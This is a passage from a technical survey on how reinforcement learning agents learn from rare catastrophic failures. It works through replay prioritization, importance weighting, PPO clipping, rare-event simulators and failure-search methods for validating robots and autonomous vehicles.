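The bias depends on the size of an error and not its sign, so it isn't really a form of caution either. Consider an action that gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.999 and +500 with probability 0.001. Its average reward is about −0.5, but uncorrected replay gives an estimate of +5.6. An agent trained this way would avoid rare large losses, but it would also gamble on rare large gains.

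In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) deliberately bias replay towards bad outcomes. Their version of Q-learning updates from a real step half the time and from the buffer the other half. When it uses the buffer, it favours actions whose rewards have varied most, and among those actions' outcomes it strongly favours the worst. An action that always gives the same reward is hardly affected. They proved convergence only for the tabular case, assuming that the replay probabilities stabilise, the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

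They also proved a condition under which the agent gives up an action that accounts for nearly all the variance in rewards. In a problem with one state, this happens if the action's advantage over a steadier one is smaller than v × (average reward − worst reward), where v is the share of updates from the buffer. With v = 0.5, the agent values the risky action at about −5,000, halfway between the true average and the worst outcome. The probability of failure hardly affects this estimate. If the action failed only once in a million trials, its true value would be +0.99, but the agent would still value it at about −5,000 once it had seen a failure.

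The table compares these methods on the risky action, which the agent should reject, and on the milder version, which it should accept.

| Replay method | Value with a loss of 10,000 | Value with a loss of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or prioritized with β = 1 | −9 | +0.5 |
| Prioritized, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | −61 | −2.1 |
| Prioritized, α = 0.6, β = 0 | −131 | −5.6 |
| Rank-based, α = 0.7, β = 0 | −1,140 | −56 |
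| Prioritized, α = 0.6, β = 0, clipped errors | +0.58 | +0.86 |
| LAP, α = 0.6 | +0.75 | +0.96 |
| *Replay For Safety*, v = 0.5 | −5,000 | −250 |

Only full correction gets both decisions right. A designer who wants more caution than the average implies can still choose a biased method, but should know how much caution it adds and whether that amount is justified.

Szlak and Shamir tested their method in two small grids. In the first, the shortest path to the goal crossed squares that gave a reward of +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, while other steps gave −1. Ordinary Q-learning took this path, and their biased agent avoided it. In the second grid, moves went astray 10% of the time and falling off a cliff gave a reward of −12. Q-learning walked along the edge, while the biased agent stayed away from it.

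Two older methods each found a safe path in only one of the two grids. The one that gives bad surprises more weight than good ones succeeded in the first grid, and the one that assumes the worst possible transitions succeeded in the second. The biased replay was the only method that found a safe path in both, but it gave up substantial reward in the first, because the squares it avoided gave +20 on average. Biased replay also needs the variance of rewards for each action in each state. A table can record this, but an agent that rarely sees the same state twice would have to estimate it.

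### Does prioritization help neural networks?

Fujimoto and colleagues cite an early ablation study, which removed one component at a time and found that prioritized replay was the most important of several improvements to DQN. In their own experiments, they added prioritized replay to TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, and tested it on five simulated robots with ten runs each. It brought no benefit, and on the hardest robot, Humanoid, the average score fell from 6,437 to 5,629.

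LAP raised the Humanoid score to 7,856. To see whether the sampling was responsible, the team also trained agents with uniform replay and a loss function equivalent to LAP, called PAL. These agents scored 8,266, and the two methods did not differ meaningfully on any of the robots, so the improvement came from the change of loss. On ten Atari games, the sampling itself seemed to matter more. LAP beat ordinary prioritized replay on nine of them, while PAL did worse than ordinary prioritized replay on six.

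*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of sampling more systematically. It compares uniform replay with the algorithm of Schaul and colleagues, a simpler version without correction weights, and a version meant to ignore noise by using a learned estimate of the *expected* TD error. For the risky action, the expected error is zero once the value estimate is correct, so random failures no longer get extra replays.

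Their main test was a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. When estimating the values of a fixed random policy in a table, all three prioritized methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the advantage shrank, and the simplified version at first made the estimates worse. The team suggests that it sampled the rewarded transition so often that the network overestimated the values of nearby states too. Those errors then caused more replays, and the overestimates spread along the chain. Updating the target network less often reduced the problem.

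When the agent also had to choose its actions, the advantage disappeared. With tabular values, no prioritized method beat uniform replay, and with neural networks the results overlapped too much to rank the methods even after 50 runs. Regularly recalculating all the priorities didn't help the networks, so outdated priorities were probably not the main problem in this task. They could still be a problem for rare failures, whose priorities can stay outdated for far longer than in a buffer of 8,000 transitions.

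Panahi and colleagues then trained DQN agents on four standard control problems, with 100 new runs for each method after tuning. Prioritization didn't speed up learning in any of them. In one of the four, Cliffworld, the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and −100 for falling off a cliff, after which it returns to the start. With uniform replay, individual runs periodically collapsed, even late in training. The prioritized methods collapsed somewhat less, and those based on the expected error were substantially more stable. This is modest evidence that prioritization can help an agent retain what it learned from a penalty. Forgetting may explain the collapses, since the buffer held only the latest 10,000 of 100,000 steps, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

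Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, address noise in another way. They train several networks and estimate two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty, E, is what more learning could remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, A, is randomness in the outcomes themselves. The priority is

p = ½ log(1 + E/A)

so noisy outcomes count for less. In a test with five actions that all paid 2 on average but differed in noise, ordinary prioritized replay kept drawing the noisiest action. The new method drew the steadier ones more often and estimated the averages more accurately.

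On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, an ensemble of ten networks using this priority had a higher median score than every baseline. One baseline was the same ensemble with TD-error priorities, so that comparison isolates the effect of the choice of priority. Measuring the effect of prioritization itself would require a comparison with the same ensemble using uniform replay.

The formula may not suit rare catastrophes, though. Its E includes the squared distance between the prediction and the latest target, which is very large for a failure. Even if the networks had learned the risky action's average and variance perfectly, a failure's priority would be about 7,000 times a success's, compared with about 1,000 times for the plain TD error. The method reduces differences in noise between actions but can widen the gap in priority between a single action's common and rare outcomes. Without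 full correction weights, its estimate could be even more biased.

In the most direct test on rare dangers, *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) trained a simulated car on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes. The algorithm maximized a driving reward while keeping a separate risk cost below a limit. This cost combined the probability of a collision with the harm it would do. It was close to zero at most steps but occasionally spiked, so uniform replay would give the critic that predicts it few spikes to learn from.

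Their priority adds the reward critic's error to the cost critic's error, with more weight on whichever is larger. If the cost error is at least five times the reward error, it gets five sixths of the weight. Li and Okhrin compared an agent trained this way with an otherwise identical one trained without prioritized replay. They tested both on 75 new scenes, with three cost limits and two versions of the cost. One version counts the risk to everyone, and the other counts only the risk to the agent's own car. The table gives the average risk to other road users.

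| Cost limit | Everyone's risk: prioritized | Everyone's risk: not prioritized | Own risk only: prioritized | Own risk only: not prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Prioritization lowered the risk in five of the six comparisons, by more than half in the best case. The spread around each average is roughly two thirds of the average or more, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The baseline isolates prioritized replay from the rest of the system, but no agent used priorities based on the reward error alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the cost error. The results also measure estimated risk, not actual crashes.

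Researchers are still looking for better signals than the TD error. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) calls it noisy and unreliable, and prioritizes unfamiliar transitions instead. It also describes a method that keeps the policy's updates stable by training the critic on transitions with large errors and the policy on those with small ones. Another method favours recent transitions with small errors, but the paper warns that this can cause forgetting by discarding older data that are still valuable. A rare failure is likely to be old and to have a large error, so this method would neglect data that an agent needs to act safely.

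## Importance weights for data from another policy

Prioritized replay needs correction weights because it samples stored transitions unevenly. An off-policy learner can need weights even when it samples evenly, because the data came from an older policy that chose actions with different probabilities. These weights determine how much a failure in an old log counts when the algorithm updates a newer policy.

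### Ratios and their products

Let μ be the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and π the target policy. The importance weight for one step is

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one did, the step counts double. To estimate the new policy's return from a whole trajectory, the algorithm multiplies the ratios for all the steps. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies.

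The product of the per-step ratios is unstable. Over a hundred steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of about 13,800, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) notes that the variance of estimates weighted this way can be infinite.

The problem remains when trajectories mix high and low ratios, as real ones usually do. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions half the time and the new policy chooses the first 75% of the time, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. A 100-step trajectory with 50 of each action gets a weight of about 0.0000006. The average weight over all possible trajectories is still 1, so a few extremely unlikely trajectories must have enormous weights. An ordinary log probably contains none of them, in which case its estimate is far too close to zero.

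The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples n if all the weights are equal, and in a large log it is about n divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step. If the new policy takes the first action 55% of the time, the mean squared weight after 100 steps is 2.7, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 370. If it takes the first action 75% of the time, the mean squared weight is about five billion, and no realistic log is large enough.

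Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, avoid the product by comparing how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there. They prove a bound on the mean squared error that is proportional to the mean squared weight divided by n, and they choose extra test runs to reduce that weight. Suppose the log comes from a policy that took the risky action 1% of the time, and the new policy takes it half the time. The mean squared weight is 25, so the effective sample size is 4% of the log. If a tenth of the data instead came from tests that always took the risky action, the effective sample size would be 39% of the data. Those tests would cause real failures outside a simulator.

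If the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, the log has no data on that action, and Li and colleagues point out that collecting more data with the old policy won't help. A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the log contains failures, because it depends only on the weights. A log from the current policy has the maximum effective sample size and may still contain no failures.

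### Trading variance for bias

*Weighted importance sampling* divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose that one of ten trials from the policy that rarely took the risky action was a risky choice that failed. The failure has a weight of 50, so ordinary importance sampling estimates the new policy's value at −50,000, five times the worst possible reward. The weighted version gives about −9,200. The weighted estimate is biased, though. With a single trial, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that trial's reward, whatever the new policy does. The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows.

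*Retrace*, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, limits the ratios themselves. It moves the estimate Q(s₀, a₀) by a fraction of

Σₜ γᵗ (c₁c₂…cₜ) δₜ, with cᵢ = λ min(1, ρᵢ)

Here δₜ is the TD error at step t, and λ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The first TD error is not multiplied by a ratio, so a failure affects the value of the action that caused it with full weight, whichever policy chose that action. The ratios only control how much the failure affects the values of earlier steps. If the new policy takes each of the ten actions before a crash a fifth as often as the old one did, the crash affects the value ten steps back with a weight of about one in ten million.

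Munos and colleagues proved that, for a table of values, the expected update always brings the estimates closer to the target policy's true values, however different the two policies are. Cutting the ratios therefore slows learning but doesn't change the values it converges to. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) explains that cutting can be wasteful because later steps can't reverse it. For example, a ratio of 0.1 followed by one of 10 has a product of 1, but Retrace uses at most 0.1.

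Many actor-critic methods learn V(s) instead of Q(s, a). V averages over actions, so the failure itself now needs a weight. *V-trace*, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed for a system in which many machines collect data with slightly outdated policies, uses the target

V(sₜ) + Σₖ γᵏ (cₜ…cₜ₊ₖ₋₁) min(ρ̄, ρₜ₊ₖ) δₜ₊ₖ

In V-trace, the limit on the ratios c affects only the speed of learning, but the limit ρ̄ changes which values the critic learns. If the critic stores a separate value for each state and has unlimited data, it learns the value of a policy somewhere between the old policy μ and the new policy π, with action probabilities proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π).

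For the running example, this bias can be large. The table gives the new policy's estimated value after unlimited data.

| Method | Risky action: old policy 50%, new 1% | Risky action: old policy 1%, new 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.5 | −0.09 |
| Importance sampling, ordinary or weighted | −0.09 (correct) | −4.5 (correct) |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 10 | −0.09 | −1.5 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 1 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

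With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace overestimates the danger of the cautious new policy by a factor of 2 and underestimates the danger of the reckless one by a factor of 25.

Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best. They compared V-trace with simpler corrections on five tasks in a 3D environment. When half of each batch came from a replay buffer, V-trace had the highest score on four of the five tasks. On all five tasks, adding replay raised V-trace's scores and lowered the scores of agents without any correction. Correction matters for ordinary performance, but these tasks didn't test whether a limit of 1 hides a rare, ruinous loss. Murphy adds that V-trace needs some fresh data from the current policy to keep its variance bounded, so an old log alone isn't enough.

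### What happens to a logged failure

Suppose the old policy took the risky action half the time and the new one takes it 1% of the time. Each logged failure from that action has a weight of 0.02. As the policy improves and its probability of taking the action falls to 0.1%, the weight falls to 0.002.

The weighted log gives the same average policy update as fresh data would, but with less noise, because it contains many failures with small weights, while fresh data would contain very few, each with full weight. If the current policy takes the risky action with probability 1%, the learner needs about 50 times as many fresh trials as logged ones for an equally precise update, and the fresh trials would cause new catastrophes. Because the average update is the same, however, the probability of the risky action falls just as slowly as it does under REINFORCE.

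The weights protect less well against forgetting. Once the risky action's probability is one in a million, a logged failure has a weight of 0.000002 and hardly affects the network. If updates for other situations then raise that probability, the weight rises in proportion, so the failure regains its influence only after the policy has begun to relapse, and only if it is still in the buffer. A critic that learns Q(s, a) from single steps avoids the problem of small weights because it needs no ratio for the action it is evaluating.

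Importance weighting works worse in the opposite case, where the new policy takes the risky action more often than the policy that produced the data. Suppose a log of 100,000 trials comes from a policy that took the risky action 1% of the time, and the new policy takes it half the time. The log holds about 1,000 risky choices, each with a weight of 50, and on average one failure. With one failure, ordinary importance sampling gives the new policy's correct value, −4.5. With no failures the estimate is +0.5, and with two it is −9.5, so whether the new policy looks good or bad depends on a single record. Truncating the weight at 1 makes the estimate steadier but shrinks the average policy update against the risky action to about a twenty-fifth of its proper size.

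In both cases, the 999 successes get the same weight as the failure. A policy ratio depends on how often each policy takes the action, not on what happens next, so it can't make up for an event that the environment rarely produces. If those 1,000 risky choices happen to include no failure, any weighting by policy ratios gives the risky action a value of +1. Correcting for a simulator that produces more failures than the real world requires a different ratio, between the transition probabilities of the two environments.

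A designer can also choose a behaviour policy that reduces the variance of the weighted gradient. Molaei and colleagues derive one that favours actions with a large effect on the gradient. On two simulated control tasks, their agent learned faster than an ordinary on-policy actor-critic. In the running example, however, their formula gives the safe action a probability of zero, because its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the gradient. The agent would take the risky action every time it collected data, which is sensible only in a simulator.

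### PPO's clip on a penalized action

PPO is an on-policy method, but it also needs a ratio. It makes several passes over each batch, and after the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define r as the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. For each sample with advantage A, the algorithm maximizes

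min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Take a failure with an advantage of −10,000 and the usual ε of 0.2.

- At r = 1, both terms are −10,000, and the gradient has its full size.
- At r = 0.7, the first term is −7,000 and the second is −8,000. The minimum is −8,000, which no longer changes with r, so the gradient is zero.
- At r = 1.5, the first term is −15,000 and the second is −12,000. The minimum is −15,000, so the gradient remains.

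The failure therefore stops lowering the action's probability once that probability has fallen by 20%. If other samples have made the action more likely, the failure has more influence than before. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives the gradient, which is proportional to r, so at r = 1.5 the failure has 1.5 times its original influence.

If each batch with a failure lowers the probability by exactly 20%, going from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 42 such batches, since 0.8⁴² is just under 10⁻⁴. The penalty's size doesn't affect this number. Batches without a failure become more common as the agent takes the action less often. If the probability changed only after failures, the 42 failures would take about 4.7 billion steps.

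The figure of 42 is approximate, partly because the clip doesn't strictly limit the ratio. The first update on each batch starts at r = 1, where the clip has no effect, so a large advantage can carry the probability far below the limit in one step. The clip then removes the failure's own gradient but doesn't bring the probability back. Gradients from other samples and the optimizer's momentum can push it further. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Depending on the task, 25% to 45% of the samples they examined met the conditions for an update to push an out-of-range ratio further out. Their version of PPO adds a gradient that pulls such ratios back.

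The risky action's probability can also fall by less than 20% per batch, or rise. With a small learning rate, an update may not reach the limit. More importantly, successes in batches without a failure make the action more likely, by up to 20% per batch. If every batch reached its limit, the action would become rarer over time only if at least 45% of batches contained a failure. That takes about 600 risky choices per batch, or 60,000 trials when the action's probability is 1%. With smaller batches, the action would become more likely over time, because the clip gives a rare loss of 10,000 and a frequent gain of 1 nearly the same maximum effect.

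Removing the clip can make performance much worse. Schulman and colleagues compared the two options on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or other penalty on large changes.

### Do weights change what a deep network learns?

These calculations assume that a sample with ten times the weight has a correspondingly larger effect on the trained network. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this assumption with image classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* and found that the effect of the weights can disappear.

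They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, for 1,000 passes over the data. They gave the two classes weights from 256:1 to 1:256, repeated each setting with nine random starts, and measured how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but by the end, the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starts.

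The result also held for BERT, a language model, when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognize paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights on BERT took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four.

The usual classification loss explains the fading. For an example that the network already classifies correctly with margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). A weight w makes it

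w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by ln w. Even a weight of 256 shifts the margin by only 5.5. If the network can separate the classes perfectly, it can keep reducing the loss by enlarging every margin, and a fixed shift of 5.5 eventually makes no difference.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, the weights change how fast it approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. The error shrinks only like 1/log t, so the weights can matter for a long time in practice. On data that no linear boundary can separate, the weights do determine the final solution.

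Regularization and early stopping can preserve the effect of importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so stops margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. With the penalty, though, the weights' influence depends on the penalty's strength, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to match the two. Removing examples from one class changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't rebalance them.

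Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weak effect of importance weights to the loss function instead. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight w gives w/m, which is the loss of an unweighted example with a margin w times smaller. The weight therefore rescales the margin, and it still matters when all margins are large. They trained networks to fit all the training data, on a cats-and-dogs set with a 10:1 imbalance and on photographs of faces with even rarer groups. Weights had little effect with the usual loss, while networks trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate. Stopping early helped with both losses, and discarding data from the common groups was a strong baseline.

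A more recent study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that the effect of the weights faded in the same way on images. On synthetic data that were not linearly separable, the effect depended on whether the model had the right form for the data.

### From classifiers to reinforcement learners

Byrd and Lipton warned that their findings had consequences for off-policy reinforcement learning, but none of these experiments trained a reinforcement learning agent. There are reasons to expect the effect of importance weights to last longer during reinforcement learning.

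A critic usually predicts a single number with a squared loss, but the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. The risky action can return +1 or −10,000, so the best prediction is a weighted average of the two. Giving failures a weight of 10 changes that average from −9 to −98, and longer training does not undo the change. Weights have a similar lasting effect on a classifier when no boundary can separate its training data.

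However, when observations are detailed, such as camera images, no two states are exactly alike. A large network could then memorize which trials failed and fit every outcome exactly, which would make the weights irrelevant. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton mislabeled 5% of their training images, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

The fading also depends on the amount of training. With the usual settings, DQN replays each transition only about eight times before deleting it, and the data keep changing, so the fading may not have time to occur. It is more likely in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm makes many passes over a fixed log, and in imitation learning, where the network often learns to classify which action a person took.

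### Learning from imbalanced logs

Offline learners can't collect more examples of a rare situation, so they can only change how much weight they give the existing ones. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that standard imitation learning, which gives every recorded step the same weight, produces policies that focus on the behaviours people demonstrated most. In its experiments, automatically reweighting the data could improve the policy without new demonstrations.

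In *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) tested a similar idea for offline reinforcement learning. Their method scores each transition by how far its state lies from the rest of the log and draws part of every batch from the unusual ones. It needs no labels, rewards or value estimates. They first tried the correction weights from prioritized replay but left them out after finding that full correction exactly cancelled the benefit.

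Leaving out the importance-weight correction is safer when the sampling score depends only on the state than it is in prioritized replay. Prioritizing by TD error samples an action's extreme outcomes more often, which biases the action's estimated value. A state-only score changes how often the network trains on each state, but not the mix of outcomes that follow from it.

In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid of two rooms. Only 5% of the 40,000 logged transitions came from the far room and the corridor leading out of it. The table shows the share of starting points in this rare region from which the agent reached the goal, and the typical error of its value estimates, averaged over 20 runs.

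| Sampling method | Success in the rare region | Value error, rare region | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized by TD error | 89% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Three quarters of each batch from the most unusual tenth of the log | 99% | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Half of each batch from the rare region, using labels | 99% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the rare region came with larger errors in the main room. The network had only two layers of 24 units, so it probably couldn't fit both regions well. The classification results predict that weighting should matter in this situation. It might have less effect in a much larger network.

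In the second, harder test, a simulated robot arm had to push a disk to a goal, and in 35 of 985 logged episodes it had to push the disk around an obstacle. Scoring single transitions didn't reliably help, because only the relation between disk, goal and obstacle was unusual, not any individual position. When Saxena and Scheinker instead scored stretches of 24 steps, using the disk's position relative to its goal, success on the rare task rose from 49% to 69%. Sampling with the correct labels gave 74%.

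Their analysis also shows that such scores can increase the sampling of rare transitions only up to a limit. If half of each batch is sampled using the scores, a rare group whose average lies five standard deviations from that of the routine data appears at most 13.5 times as often as under uniform sampling, however rare it is. At ten standard deviations the limit is 51 times. A failure that follows from an ordinary-looking state is sampled no more often than under uniform sampling. The risky action is an extreme case, because its failures and successes start from the same state and differ only in the reward, which the score is designed to leave out.

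## Training in simulators that make rare events frequent

Policy-ratio weights can't help when the environment itself rarely produces the decisive event. In a simulator, the designer can often set that event's probability directly. The learner then sees many failures, and importance weights (here, true probability divided by simulated probability) correct for the change.

### The risky action in a simulator

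Suppose a simulator makes the risky action fail half the time instead of once in 1,000 trials. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each success gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. After weighting, a failure counts as −20 and a success as about +2, so the average is

0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 1.998 = −9.001

which is the true value. Without the weights, the average would be about −5,000, and the agent would wrongly reject the milder version of the action too.

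The weighted estimate is unbiased at any simulated rate between 0 and 1, but its noise depends heavily on the rate.

| Simulated failure rate | Weight of a failure | Standard deviation of one trial | Trials for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true rate) | 1 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 30 | 920 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 11 | 120 |
| 91% | 0.0011 | 6 | 40 |
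| 99.9% | 0.001 | 32 | 1,000 |

Very high failure rates add noise because successes become rare and each one has a large weight. At the best rate, each outcome appears in proportion to how much it contributes to the value. Failures contribute 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 and successes contribute 0.999, so failures should make up 10/10.999 of the trials, or 91%.

More frequent failures also make policy updates more reliable. In the earlier REINFORCE example, 95% of batches contained no failure and made the risky action more likely. If half of the simulated risky choices fail, the average update stays the same, but a batch with 50 risky choices makes the risky action more likely only if it contains fewer than five failures, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. However, the learner has to apply the weight to the full loss. If it clips rewards to ±1 first, it still values the risky action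 at +0.998.

### An event rate that adapts

A designer usually doesn't know the best rate in advance, because it depends on the values that the algorithm is trying to learn. Frank and colleagues estimate the two together. Their algorithm needs to know ε(s), the rare event's true probability in state s, and to control the simulated probability, ε̂(s), but it doesn't need to know or change anything else about the dynamics. It works as follows:

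1. It starts with ε̂(s) = 1/2 in every state.
2. At each step, it triggers the rare event with probability ε̂(s). The transition gets a weight w of ε/ε̂ if the event occurs and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it doesn't.
3. It updates the value estimate with the TD error w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s).
4. It keeps running estimates of how much rare events contribute to the state's value, T(s), and how much normal transitions contribute, U(s). It then sets ε̂(s) to |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|), within limits that stop either kind of transition from disappearing.

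For the risky action, this rule gives the 91% calculated above. Frank and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge, whether they are stored in a table or computed as a linear function of the state's features.

They first tested the algorithm on random problems with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the environment entered with probability 0.001 per step. Entering it gave a positive reward of about 10,000. Ordinary TD learning ran 2,300 steps for every step of the new algorithm, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. Averaged over 70 runs, the new algorithm was still more accurate. It was also nearly as accurate as an older method that requires full knowledge and control of every transition probability.

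The second test was a simulated telecommunications network in which nine links connected ten cities, so any link failure cut off part of the network. Delivered traffic earned money once a day, while undelivered traffic cost 200 times as much every hour. Each link failed about once in four years and stayed down for about 12 hours. The paper gives the daily chance of at least one failure as 0.00896, although nine such links would give about 0.006. The algorithm raised this chance to 0.155, so each simulated link failed about every 54 days. Its value estimate settled quickly, while ordinary TD's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

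Both tests evaluated a fixed policy. In the network test, a simple rule added capacity whenever a link reached 90% of its load, and no learner used the estimates to build a network with spare routes. The tests are therefore evidence of faster evaluation, but they don't show that an agent learned to prepare for failures.

The method also assumes that rare events don't depend on the agent's current action, though an agent could still learn to avoid states where such events are likely or severe. The risky action violates this assumption because only one of the two actions can lead to failure. Weighting still works in that case if the simulator can change that action's failure rate, but Frank and colleagues' algorithm has only one rate per state.

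### Learning which conditions to simulate

*Off-Environment RL with Rare Events* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2016) applies the idea to policy gradients. The designer specifies the conditions that the simulator can control, such as wind speed or friction, and their true distribution, but doesn't have to identify the important rare events. The algorithm, OFFER, alternates between two steps. It first runs an episode under simulated conditions and updates the policy, weighting the update by the episode's true probability divided by its simulated probability. It then adjusts the distribution of simulated conditions to reduce the variance of that update. Winds that crash a helicopter have a large effect on the update, so they should become more common in the simulator.

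OFFER did improve a policy. Ciosek and Whiteson tested it on a simulated robot arm and on three versions of mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Averaged over 48 runs, OFFER incurred much lower penalties than an ordinary policy gradient on all four tasks.

But the second step may work poorly at first. Its formula raises the simulated probability of each sampled episode in proportion to the squared size of that episode's policy update. If the risky action has only succeeded so far, this makes successes more common and failures rarer. A designer can avoid this by starting with conditions in which failures are already fairly frequent. The weight is also a product over all steps of the episode, so it can become as unstable as the products of policy ratios.

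### Predicting where an agent will fail

A designer can also leave the event rates unchanged and start episodes in the conditions where failure is most likely. Uesato and colleagues did this for a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would take more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Training a failure predictor on the final agent's own falls would take far more.

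They instead trained the predictor on data from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the agent failed often. It takes a starting condition and the stage of training and estimates the probability of failure. To search for a failure, the algorithm draws many random starting conditions, tests the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure across five agents in each setting.

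| Search method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

Uesato and colleagues also tested agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure and was usually better than random testing. But one agent handled all of its old failures correctly and still fell from other starting positions. An agent can learn the particular cases it trained on and still have the underlying weakness, so success on past failures is weak evidence of safety.

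To estimate how often failures happen, rather than just find one, Uesato and colleagues choose each starting condition with a probability proportional to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with 100 times the predicted risk gets ten times as many tests relative to its natural frequency, and they weight the results to correct for this uneven sampling. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every condition that can cause failure has some chance of being chosen. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

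The difference matters when a designer has to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the designer would have had to pick one of those at random. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates gave an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the conditions that trigger it as safe, and the search will avoid them.

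### Training the traffic around a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, train a reinforcement learner to create dangerous situations by controlling the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles usually drive as people do, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Weighting the resulting crashes then gives an estimate of the car's crash rate in ordinary traffic.

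This learner has a rare-event problem too, because almost nothing it does causes a crash. Most steps add noise to the policy gradient without changing its average. *Dense* reinforcement learning removes these uncritical steps from the training data and connects the remaining ones as if they were consecutive. It identifies critical steps with a deliberately broad estimate of whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as one second. Feng and colleagues proved that this greatly reduces the variance of the gradient without biasing it.

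The first test of the method used a simpler task, in which PPO controlled the eight nearest vehicles and got a reward of 20 for each crash it caused. The method removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. PPO learned to cause more crashes with the reduced data but made no progress with the full data. Discarding data helped here because the irrelevant steps could be identified in advance. That wouldn't be possible when danger isn't visible beforehand, as with the risky action.

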